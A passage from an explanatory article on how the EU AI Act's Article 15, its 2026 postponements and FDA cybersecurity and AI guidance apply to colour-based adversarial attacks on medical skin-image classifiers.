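Finlayson and colleagues were unsure when regulators should step in. Early rules might protect patients before attacks became common, but they might also write the wrong threat into law and slow the development of useful software. The European Union acted fairly early with its AI Act of 2024, but has since postponed the relevant parts.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit weaknesses and change their outputs. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The European Commission's web page *Article 15*, which contains the legal text and a non-binding summary, also lists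 adversarial examples among the attacks developers should guard against.

A colour attack seems to fit that description, whether it uses a tint or faint noise. An accidental tint from a warm lamp would fall under the robustness requirement instead, because high-risk systems should also be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The dishonest clinic is a harder case because it has permission to submit images, so a lawyer could argue that it isn't an "unauthorised third party". The sentence on adversarial examples is probably the better basis for including fraud by a customer, since it applies regardless of who made them.

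Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical AI product is high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Most diagnostic image classifiers meet that condition, but some low-risk devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, do not.

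The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Industry associations had asked for medical devices to follow device law alone. Taylor Wessing reports that the European Parliament had proposed something similar, but that only machinery moved to the separate regime.

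A classifier already on the market before 2 August 2028 is exempt from Article 15 unless its design changes significantly afterwards, and the developer may keep selling new copies of the same model. A skin app released in July 2028 with a serious colour weakness could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting Article 15, though device law would still apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some that public hospitals use, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

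The requirements could also be reduced before they apply. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit Article 15 for those products, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. A separate proposal of December 2025 could go further and remove medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements altogether, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026), an analysis by another law firm. The effect on colour attacks would depend on whether the device rules then required protection against adversarial examples.

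Even when it applies in full, Article 15 does not require a test against colour changes. Developers can choose measures that suit the risks, and phrases such as "where appropriate" give them wide discretion. A developer might test a skin classifier only against small pixel changes and claim to have dealt with adversarial examples, although networks hardened against such changes have failed badly when hues were shifted. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the technical standards and benchmarks that will spell out what they require. A standard for skin classifiers could name a range of lamps and phones and require developers to report how many melanomas their classifiers miss across that range.

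### What the FDA recommends

American rules on this subject consist largely of FDA guidance, which describes what the agency would like manufacturers to submit but creates no legal duty. The cybersecurity guidance of 3 February 2026 covers any device that contains software, including devices that never connect to a network and those that manufacturers may sell without prior review. It recommends that manufacturers model possible threats, assess the risks and test the device's security. A manufacturer could include tinted photographs among these threats.

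Part of the document explains a binding law, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which applies to a narrower group called cyber devices. Their manufacturers must have cybersecurity plans, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a list of the device's software components. None of these general duties specifies a test against colour changes. A component list would help a hospital find a product with a faulty software library, but it would not reveal that a pink cast lowers a classifier's melanoma score.

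The FDA also published draft guidance specifically on AI in January 2025. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* gives recommendations for managing AI devices throughout their use and for applications to sell them. It was still a draft in July 2026, labelled "Not for implementation", and an FDA agenda places the final version on the B-list, below the agency's first priorities. The final version would also be non-binding, so it could encourage tests under different lamps and cameras but could not by itself require them.
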